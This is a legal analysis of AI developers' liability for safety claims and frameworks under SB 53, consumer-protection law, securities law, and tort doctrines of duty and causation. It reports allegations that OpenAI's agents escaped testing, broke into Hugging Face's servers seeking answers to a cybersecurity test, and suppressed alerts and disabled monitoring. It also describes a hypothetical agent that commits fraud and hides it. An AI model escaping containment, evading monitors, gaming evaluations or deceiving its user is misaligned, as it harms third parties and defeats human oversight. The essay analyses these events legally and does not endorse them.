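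Whether a sentence is a statement of fact or a promise depends partly on its grammar. "We monitor our agents during testing" is a statement of fact, "we will monitor our agents" is a promise, and "we aim to monitor our agents appropriately" is barely either. A lawyer trying to protect a developer from misrepresentation claims would prefer the third version, although the public would learn the least from it.

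### SB 53's ban on false statements

SB 53 avoids the reliance problem by banning some false statements directly. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or was harmed by it.

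The ban covers statements outside the framework, such as blog posts, interviews and testimony to legislators. Covering these statements is probably its main use against large developers, since the state can already penalize them for breaking the framework itself. The ban on false statements about risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the act's penalties apply only to large ones, so the state might have to use another law against the smaller ones.

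A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The developer has to meet both conditions, so an honest executive who carelessly repeats an outdated test result is not protected. The standard is therefore close to the one for negligent misrepresentation, except that it does not require reliance.

The dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune reported, shows how the exception might work. The dispute depended on how to read ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI had said that it followed the framework, and a court later preferred the Midas Project's reading, the statement would have been false. OpenAI could still avoid a penalty for it by showing that its own reading was honest and reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse OpenAI for failing to follow the framework.

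The ban helps an injured person less, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. A private plaintiff could try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation. But when the unlawful practice is a misrepresentation, California courts have generally required the plaintiff to prove reliance as well as a loss.

### Why consumer-protection law is easier

Every state bans deceptive business practices. An attorney general who sues under these laws usually has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. Iowa's attorney general, for example, can seek an injunction or reimbursement over a false claim without proving reliance, damages or an intent to deceive.

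Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission has applied a similar rule to companies that break their own privacy policies, treating the broken promises as deceptive even though hardly anyone reads the policies. Most of the companies settled, so courts have tested the theory less often than its long history suggests. Still, a privacy policy is probably the closest existing document to a safety framework, because companies use both to tell the public how they will behave where the public cannot see.

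The penalties can also be large. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and a judge may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 per violation. At that rate, the penalties for 800 violations would total $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

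Developers have a constitutional defense, because consumer-protection laws can punish misleading commercial speech much more freely than other speech. The leading California case is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). After critics accused Nike's foreign suppliers of mistreating workers, the company defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky sued under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalization.

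The California Supreme Court held, 4 to 3, that these statements were commercial speech. It considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, was addressing people who might buy them, and was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

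The *Kasky* test seems to fit a framework fairly well where the framework describes the developer's own testing, because developers sell access to their models and business customers care whether the models are safe. The test fits less well where a developer predicts how AI will affect the world or argues for a particular law.

Developers can also point out that they have other audiences and that SB 53 compels them to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court treated social media companies' reports on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech as noncommercial speech, and held that California probably could not require them. A developer could argue the same about its views on catastrophic risk, but a claim that it ran a particular test looks much more like an ordinary factual statement about a product. Even if a court treated the whole framework as noncommercial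 speech, the Constitution would not protect deliberate fraud, though the state would need much stronger evidence of what the company knew.

### The states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states share lawyers and use long identical passages in their complaints. Every attorney general except Arizona's is a Republican, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

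The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy association, describes the core allegation as deceptive marketing of ChatGPT as safe while OpenAI sped up its safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix list several more specific targets, most of them outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework:

- assurances to parents about children's safety
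- claims that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable"
- the company's classification of its app as suitable for users from age 12 or 13
- its presentation of itself as a nonprofit, a status that the states say it has largely abandoned
- a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not fulfill

These statements vary in strength as evidence. OpenAI will probably call "trustworthy and reliable" puffery. The age classification is more concrete, because a parent could reasonably take it to mean that someone had judged the app suitable for a 13-year-old. The computing pledge is a promise, probably the one OpenAI made in July 2023 to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling superintelligent AI. To prove fraud, the states would have to show that OpenAI never intended to keep that promise. Consumer-protection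 law may allow a simpler argument, that the company kept benefiting from the pledge after it had stopped carrying it out.

The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Of the states' allegations, this one is closest to the subject of a safety framework. "Adequate" is a matter of opinion, so the states will need to connect it to particular tests that OpenAI described but did not run, or ran in a much weaker form. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and several of the suits cite the company's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face.

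Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring stronger protections for users. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who found OpenAI's safety claims deceptive could order the company to stop making them, but would need another reason to restrict its model development.

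In response, OpenAI has mainly pointed to its protections for children. It said it had built age-specific safeguards "that many other AI products lack," but conceded that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The Associated Press notes that the events alleged may all predate that release. It also reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Later safeguards do not make earlier statements true, although they may persuade a judge that an injunction is less urgent.

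Florida had sued first, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's page about parental controls. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Florida names Sam Altman as well as the company, and its ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and violations of the state's consumer-protection act. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The fraud count requires proof of reliance and of what OpenAI knew, so the consumer-protection count could succeed even if the fraud count fails. EPIC reports that Florida also wants an order preventing OpenAI from continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe, which suits a deception claim better than a limit on research would.

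In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and later said the pause had ended on October 1. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Because many courts are considering similar claims, one judge could treat a statement as puffery while another lets a jury decide whether it was deceptive.

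The parties may settle before any of these rulings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of its platforms, and many of the allegations against OpenAI resemble those claims. A settlement would set no precedent on how specific a safety statement has to be to support a misrepresentation claim.

California's November suit is a better test for statements about internal safety practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments that they could not escape. The state says OpenAI missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The alleged assurances are mostly statements of present fact, and the state can check them against logs and alerts. Boone reports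 that the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI could reply that "robust" is an opinion and that no reasonable reader would take it as a guarantee against every escape. That would be a fair defense to a single unforeseen failure, but a weaker one if the state proves that employees knew about repeated escapes while the company was still describing its controls as strong. In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its "internal policies" but does not name the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that since the attack it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

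### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, which sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026, also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but their argument is almost the opposite of the states'. After summarizing what the companies' leaders have said about catastrophic risk, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They want the court to believe these statements and act on them.

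The nonprofits open their complaint by quoting executives and company documents rather than promises in safety frameworks. They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." They also quote warnings by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." They say the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, which, if true, would mean the published frameworks are inadequate.

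The executives' statements are useful evidence that the companies foresaw the danger. But each company can object to evidence of what its rivals said, since Amodei, for example, does not speak for Google. A forecast of possible extinction also does not establish that any particular model is now harming the plaintiffs.

The nonprofits say the companies are creating a public nuisance because their models threaten people's health and disrupt computers and other property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to respond. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that such a diversion can count as the lost money or property that the Unfair Competition Law requires. Since the claim is about dangerous conduct, the nonprofits may not have to show they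 relied on anything the companies said.

The nonprofits want an order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. A judge may hesitate to halt much of an industry under a general business practices law, especially while Congress is considering how to regulate that industry. Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits sued, and the other companies did not immediately respond. The case was three weeks old at the start of December.

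### Investors

Investors can often avoid the reliance requirement most easily. Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act, someone who buys shares issued in a registered public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company lied, and usually do not have to prove that they read the document. If an investor bought 100 shares at an offering price of $50, and the price fell to $30 after news that the company had hidden failed safety tests, damages would start at $2,000. The company could reduce this amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

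Investors who buy shares later on the stock market normally sue under the federal rule against securities fraud. They must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts can presume that these investors relied on a public misstatement because it affected the market price. California refused to adopt this presumption for common-law fraud.

Investors still need a sufficiently specific statement. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its ethics code, a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim based on the code. It called such codes inherently aspirational and noted that securities rules effectively required the company to publish one. Developers covered by SB 53 could make the same argument about their frameworks. But after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in 2010, a federal judge in Texas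 let investors pursue claims that BP had misdescribed how widely its safety management system applied. A developer would be more like BP if it told investors that it used a framework for all its models but exempted those it used internally.

Companies preparing to sell shares also have to describe the risks to their business. In an amended registration statement dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. The warning should help Anthropic against investors who later claim that it hid the risk. Two days after the date of the filing, the nonprofits quoted the warning in their complaint as evidence that Anthropic knew how dangerous its work was.

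A risk warning can mislead if it describes something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim against Facebook to proceed. Facebook had warned investors that users' data could be misused, but the warnings did not mention that Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. A developer that warns investors its models "could" escape its controls would face a similar claim if it already knew of serious escapes. No court appears to have decided an investor's claim about a frontier safety framework. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to the people the model injured.

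## What else must an injured person prove?

Proving that a developer violated its framework usually establishes, at most, a breach. The developer can still win if its commitment concerned a different danger, if it had no duty to protect the plaintiff from that kind of loss, or if the injury would probably have happened anyway. Causation may be the hardest to prove, because it often depends on what an unperformed test would have shown.

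### A bioweapons test and a suicidal user

In most AI injury suits so far, plaintiffs blame a chatbot for a user's suicide, delusions or violence. SB 53 does not require a framework to address these harms.

Suppose a developer promises to test each model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then skips the test. A user later kills himself after the chatbot encourages him. The broken promise would be almost no help to his family in court. Under section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe because the risk that made handing her the gun careless was that she might shoot someone.

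Section 1104 of California's Evidence Code excludes evidence that someone is generally careless if a party offers it to prove that they were careless on a particular occasion. The family therefore cannot argue that a company careless about bioweapons was probably careless about suicidal users too.

The framework could still help the family a little. It might show that the developer had staff who could test a model before release and a procedure for delaying one that failed. That would suggest the developer had the resources to do the same for self-harm, but not that a good test for self-harm existed. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, which sounds closer to the cases about delusions, but its focus is manipulation on a large scale.

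These families will usually do better with documents about the danger that hurt them, such as a company's rules for its chatbot's behavior or its promises to parents. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a call for legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group wants Congress to make companies test for child safety and publish the results. Unlike SB 53, such a law would give families records about the kind of danger that hurt them.

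### When does a developer owe a duty?

Judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty, and juries decide whether the defendant breached it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains this division in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). If a judge rules that a developer owed no duty, the case can end before a jury sees the developer's framework.

Duty is rarely hard to establish when a developer's own conduct creates a risk of death, bodily injury or property damage. Suicide counts as physical harm, so a bereaved family can establish duty more easily than a user who lost only money.

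Plaintiffs generally cannot recover for purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless they had a contract or another special relationship with the defendant. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. If an AI model took a payment network offline and 10,000 shops each lost $2,000 in sales, the same rule would probably apply to their combined loss of $20 million.

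The rule could even affect the hospital whose records a developer's model corrupted. The hospital would argue that its $6 million repair bill was for property damage, and the developer might reply that the computers still worked and only data was lost. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The hospital seems to have the better argument, since its systems were unusable until it repaired them.

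Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the rule on financial loss seems clearly wrong. A user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds strangers to do it. Most people would expect the developer to pay if it carelessly released a model prone to fraud. But under existing law, the developer merely caused a financial loss to people it had no relationship with. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose escaped parrot gives bad investment tips.

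Ramakrishnan's solution is a new, narrow duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. One argument for this duty relies on developers' voluntary safety commitments to governments, including the U.S. government. Victims of a fraudulent agent probably never read those commitments, but governments obtained them partly to protect the victims and may have held off on regulation because of them. Ramakrishnan argues that developers should therefore not be able to deny the responsibility they accepted.

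This is probably the most ambitious use of published commitments in tort law, because the commitment would help create the duty as well as prove its breach. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this use would extend existing law. Courts have long worried that defendants could be liable to an unlimited number of people for financial loss, a concern the California Supreme Court emphasized in the gas leak case. A judge might be more willing to accept the duty for fraud than for accidental outages, since fraud has definite victims and the law already treats it as a serious wrong.

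Emotional harm falls somewhere in between. California, for example, lets a parent who sees a car kill her child recover for her distress, but courts often reject claims by people further removed from an accident. If someone suffered months of delusions after using a chatbot, but no physical injury, their claim would have to fit one of the limited categories courts recognize. The user might argue that the company took on a duty toward them as a customer. Ramakrishnan warns against a general duty to avoid emotional distress because it could make a developer liable for retiring a model that users loved. Some users did grieve when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025.

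### Crimes by other people

A developer will often argue that it has no duty to control criminals who misuse its model. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but they are less likely to do so when the defendant let a dangerous thing reach someone who misused it. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory with poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material has a duty to protect the public from its theft and misuse.

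Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to a developer that fails to protect its model weights from an insider, who steals them and uses the model to kill people. A published framework would be useful evidence in such a case because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. The plaintiff could point to a safeguard that the developer had promised against this kind of theft.

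The argument is harder when a criminal uses a model the developer released to everyone. The developer can argue that millions of people use the model lawfully and that no safeguard stops every criminal. The plaintiff also has to show which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan notes that a company that runs a model on its own servers can log its use, while anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately. A developer that releases weights openly may therefore create more risk and leave victims with less evidence.

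### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot company's duty came from a case that did not depend on a safety framework. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), she blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards, and her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

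In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She accepted that releasing the app could create a duty because it exposed users to a foreseeable risk. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

The ruling helps other families, but Garcia had not yet proved that Character.AI was careless or that it caused her son's death. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered causation.

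A plaintiff who proves every element of negligence may still go uncompensated if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people to compete with its other creditors.

Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one. In 2023, a California trial judge reached the opposite conclusion about social media platforms but let negligence claims against them proceed. If software is a product, a plaintiff may be able to bring a strict liability claim. But product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. The developer was running the model in-house, so the hospital would have to rely on negligence however courts classify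 software.

### What would the skipped test have found?

A plaintiff also has to prove that the breach caused the injury. If a developer skipped a test and its model later hurt someone, the plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened if the developer had run the test.

In a civil case, "probably" means a likelihood above 50 percent. Suppose the hospital's experts conclude that the skipped test had a 70 percent chance of revealing the model's tendency to break into networks. They also think that, if the test had revealed it, there was an 80 percent chance that the developer would have fixed the problem before engineers used the model. The chance that testing would have prevented the break-in is then

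0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, or 56 percent.

The hospital wins on causation and can recover its full $6 million. If the test had only a 60 percent chance of revealing the problem, the result would be 0.60 × 0.80, or 48 percent, and the hospital would normally recover nothing. A modest disagreement between experts about one number could therefore decide the case.

The calculation also assumes that the fix would have worked. If it had only an 85 percent chance of working, the 56 percent would fall to about 48 percent. Each additional step a plaintiff has to prove makes it harder to keep the overall probability above half, even when every step is likely on its own.

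A framework can help the hospital with the second number, the chance of a fix. If the developer promised to withhold any model that failed the test until it had fixed the problem, the hospital can argue that this chance was much higher than 80 percent. At 95 percent, even a test with a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw would bring the combined chance to 57 percent. The developer could reply that it would have used the model anyway, but its lawyers would be reluctant to tell a jury that it would have broken a second promise. A framework that promised only to "consider" the results would help the hospital much less.

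Better evidence may also be available. If the developer kept a copy of the model, the hospital's experts could run the missing test on it. They could also check how often the developer delayed earlier models after bad results. Neither method is perfect. For example, experts who design a test after an accident may design it around the behavior that caused the accident.

Sometimes a developer is clearly negligent but no individual victim can prove causation. Suppose a $50,000 monitor would reduce the chance of an escape causing $50 million in damage from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. The monitor is worth buying under Learned Hand's formula, but if the developer went without it and an escape occurred, there would be only a 20 percent chance that the monitor would have prevented it. The victims would lose under the ordinary rule, and so would the victims of every similar escape. A precaution can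 be well worth having even if it reduces a risk by less than half, and many AI safeguards may be of this kind.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on causation

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that this requirement could leave innocent people without compensation. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user has no reason to suspect anything. To recover from the developer, victims would have to identify a particular precaution that it failed to take and show that this precaution would have prevented the theft, which Weil thinks may be impossible.

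Causation is even harder to prove because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's bad behavior back to a missing step in its training or testing, so an expert may have little basis for saying what one more test would have changed. Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers strict liability for such cases, partly because courts would not have to decide difficult technical questions about reasonable care.

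Ramakrishnan replies that courts are more flexible about causation than Weil suggests, especially when the defendant was clearly careless. The leading example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Doctors or pharmacists at a naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. She developed a rare, fatal lung disease. The government admitted the error but denied that the overdose had caused her illness, and hardly anyone had studied the drug at such a high dose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the law forbids overdoses because they make injuries from a drug more likely. When someone commits a wrong of this kind and the expected type of injury follows, a court can infer that the wrong caused it. The appeals court upheld the award to her family.

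Ramakrishnan gives other examples. When a company fails to warn people of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, because that is hard to prove. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a sailor who had been missing for more than five hours. Nobody could say that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court held the shipowner liable.

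The most useful case for a plaintiff in California may be *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites briefly. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that skips a promised test has likewise failed to create evidence that could settle the question of causation. The developer could distinguish *Haft* by arguing that the legislature required lifeguards or signs, while SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the company. It could also offer to let the hospital's experts run the test on a saved copy of the model.

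Given these cases, Weil's conclusion is too pessimistic for claims like the hospital's. The hospital can point to a specific precaution in the framework, and clear proof that the developer ignored it may persuade a judge to let a jury decide a close causation question. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide breach and causation together and return a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help the plaintiff on both. A plaintiff at 48 percent in the hospital example would have a reasonable chance of reaching a jury.

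But courts are unlikely to relax the rules enough to help a plaintiff whose best estimate is 20 percent. The overdose in *Zuchowicz* also introduced a new danger, whereas skipping a test leaves an existing danger undiscovered. And the leniency that Ramakrishnan describes depends on a clear breach. If the developer kept every promise in its framework and its model committed fraud anyway, the victims would again have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

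Ramakrishnan's second answer for those victims is that releasing the model may itself have been negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be liable for selling a drug that it should have known was too dangerous for anyone to use. If a jury found that a developer should have known the same about its model, causation would be much simpler. The victims would no longer have to prove what another test would have found, because the fraud would not have happened if the model had stayed off the market. But they would have to persuade the jury that the model's risks outweighed all its benefits, which is much harder than showing that the developer skipped a test. Weil expects courts to avoid that question and ask only whether the developer used established safety practices.

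### Can a developer blame the AI?

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill before it passed, found no case in which this defense had succeeded. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars.

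The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that defendants could still offer such evidence and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The final law expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

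Under AB 316, the developer in the hospital case could not deny responsibility by arguing that the agent decided by itself to break in. It could still argue that no test available at the time would have revealed the agent's tendency to do so. That argument also involves the agent's unexpected behavior, but it concerns whether the developer could have prevented the harm. AB 316 therefore removes a defense without making causation easier to prove.

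### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is much closer to what frameworks are meant to prevent than the harms in the chatbot suits are. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim, made in its complaint, that about 700 agents took part. Boone reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

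The damage seems to have been far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but a promise to contain or monitor agents during testing would still have been meant to guard against this kind of danger. If OpenAI had broken such a promise and Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI could not easily argue that the promise was meant to guard against something else.

OpenAI would also have trouble calling the attack unforeseeable. The California Attorney General alleges that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls this one "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying the agents had acted on their own.

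Duty would be more contentious. Hugging Face's losses are probably mainly the cost of investigating the attack and repairing and securing its systems. OpenAI might argue that these losses are purely financial. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its servers, and a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI alleges that the agents uploaded malicious files. The customers whose datasets the agents accessed would have a weaker case unless they could show that the access had caused them a loss.

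Causation may be easier to prove here than in the case of a skipped test, because the state alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, so a monitor would have had several chances to catch them. Suppose there were three earlier escapes, and a properly run monitor had an independent 40 percent chance of noticing each one. It would have missed all three about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and caught at least one about 78 percent of the time. If there was also an 80 percent chance that OpenAI would then have stopped the tests or repaired the environment, the chance of preventing the attack would be about 63 percent. The real numbers would have to come from OpenAI's logs.

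Those records may be hard to get. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. A plaintiff would want to know about the others, especially any that happened before July, because they could show that OpenAI knew its containment was failing and had time to act.

The claims that followed the attack have not tested this negligence argument. California's suit seeks civil penalties and restitution, but no damages for Hugging Face.

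The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. If the group can prove this, its evidence would help almost any later plaintiff. But the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit, so OpenAI will probably challenge the group's right to sue.

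By early December 2026, neither Hugging Face nor its customers appeared to have sued OpenAI for damages. Hugging Face may prefer a private settlement, since several large AI developers, including OpenAI, publish models on its platform.

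## Why might liability lead developers to promise less?

A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, and it is easier to prove that the developer broke it. If courts treat broken promises as evidence of carelessness, a developer can reduce its legal risk by making fewer promises and wording them loosely. But a strong framework can still cost less if it prevents enough accidents, or if juries are hard on developers that promise little.

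Suppose a safety team drafts this sentence for its framework: "Before release, two outside teams will each test every new model for four weeks." The developer would break this promise if one team dropped out, if testing ended after three weeks, or if managers released an updated model without testing because they did not consider it new. A plaintiff could prove most of these failures from dates alone. The company's lawyer suggests writing "We arrange external testing where appropriate" instead. The developer could do almost anything without clearly breaking that promise.

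The lawyer may not object to testing. If the developer will run the same tests either way, the first sentence adds legal risk without making anyone safer. Och's advice that companies keep their AI policies realistic is sensible for the same reason, since promises a company doesn't intend to keep protect no one. However, the advice also applies to ambitious but achievable promises, which may push a company to do better than it otherwise would.

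A developer that fears lawsuits might also investigate less, so that nobody at the company knows how dangerous a model is, or keep fewer records of the problems its employees know about. These effects do not have to occur together. Anthropic, for example, tests for hacking ability without promising a threshold for it. A developer that stops investigating is probably worse for the public than one that stops making promises, because it cannot fix a danger it has not found.

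### When is a weak framework cheaper?

An example with invented numbers shows when promising less saves a developer money. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the victims sue if it does. The developer loses 60 percent of such suits if it broke a promise in its framework and 20 percent if it did not. It can choose a strong framework, full of specific promises, or a weak one. It will break a promise 20 percent of the time under the strong framework and 5 percent of the time under the weak one.

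With the strong framework, the developer's chance of losing a suit is

(0.20 × 0.60) + (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.28.

Its expected liability is therefore 0.02 × 0.28 × $1 billion, or $5.6 million. With the weak framework, its chance of losing is

(0.05 × 0.60) + (0.95 × 0.20) = 0.22,

and its expected liability is $4.4 million. The weak framework saves the developer $1.2 million, although the public faces exactly the same risk.

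But a strong framework is meant to make accidents less likely. If it reduced the chance of harm from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, the developer's expected liability would fall to $4.2 million, and the strong framework would be cheaper. To break even, it would have to reduce the chance of harm to about 1.57 percent, which means preventing a little over a fifth of the accidents.

If the strong framework reduced the chance of harm only to 1.8 percent, it would prevent $2 million of expected harm to the public, but the developer's expected liability would be $5.04 million, which is $640,000 more than with the weak framework. When the improvement is this small, liability discourages the developer from adopting a framework that would make people safer.

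Juries could also reverse the result by punishing weak frameworks. A plaintiff might show that most rivals promise outside testing and that the defendant's framework contains almost nothing about it. Suppose such evidence raised the developer's chance of losing from 20 to 30 percent when it had a weak framework and had broken no promise. Its expected liability would rise to $6.3 million, compared with $5.6 million for the strong framework. An increase to just over 26 percent would make the two equal.

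| Assumption | Strong framework | Weak framework | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave a 2 percent chance of harm | $5.6 million | $4.4 million | Weak |
| Strong framework cuts the chance to 1.8 percent | $5.04 million | $4.4 million | Weak |
| Strong framework cuts the chance to 1.5 percent | $4.2 million | $4.4 million | Strong |
| Juries punish weak frameworks | $5.6 million | $6.3 million | Strong |

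The developer can also get better at keeping its promises. Each percentage point it cuts from its chance of breaking the strong framework is worth $80,000. If it broke the strong framework only 5 percent of the time, the two frameworks would cost it the same, even if the strong one prevented no accidents.

The example leaves out some costs that favor the weak framework. If the strong framework cost an extra $1 million to carry out, it would have to reduce the chance of harm to about 1.2 percent before the developer came out ahead. If the state collected the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million every time a developer broke its framework, the strong framework would cost another $150,000 in expected penalties, whether or not there was an accident. The example also leaves out the possibility that customers would pay more for a model with stronger commitments.

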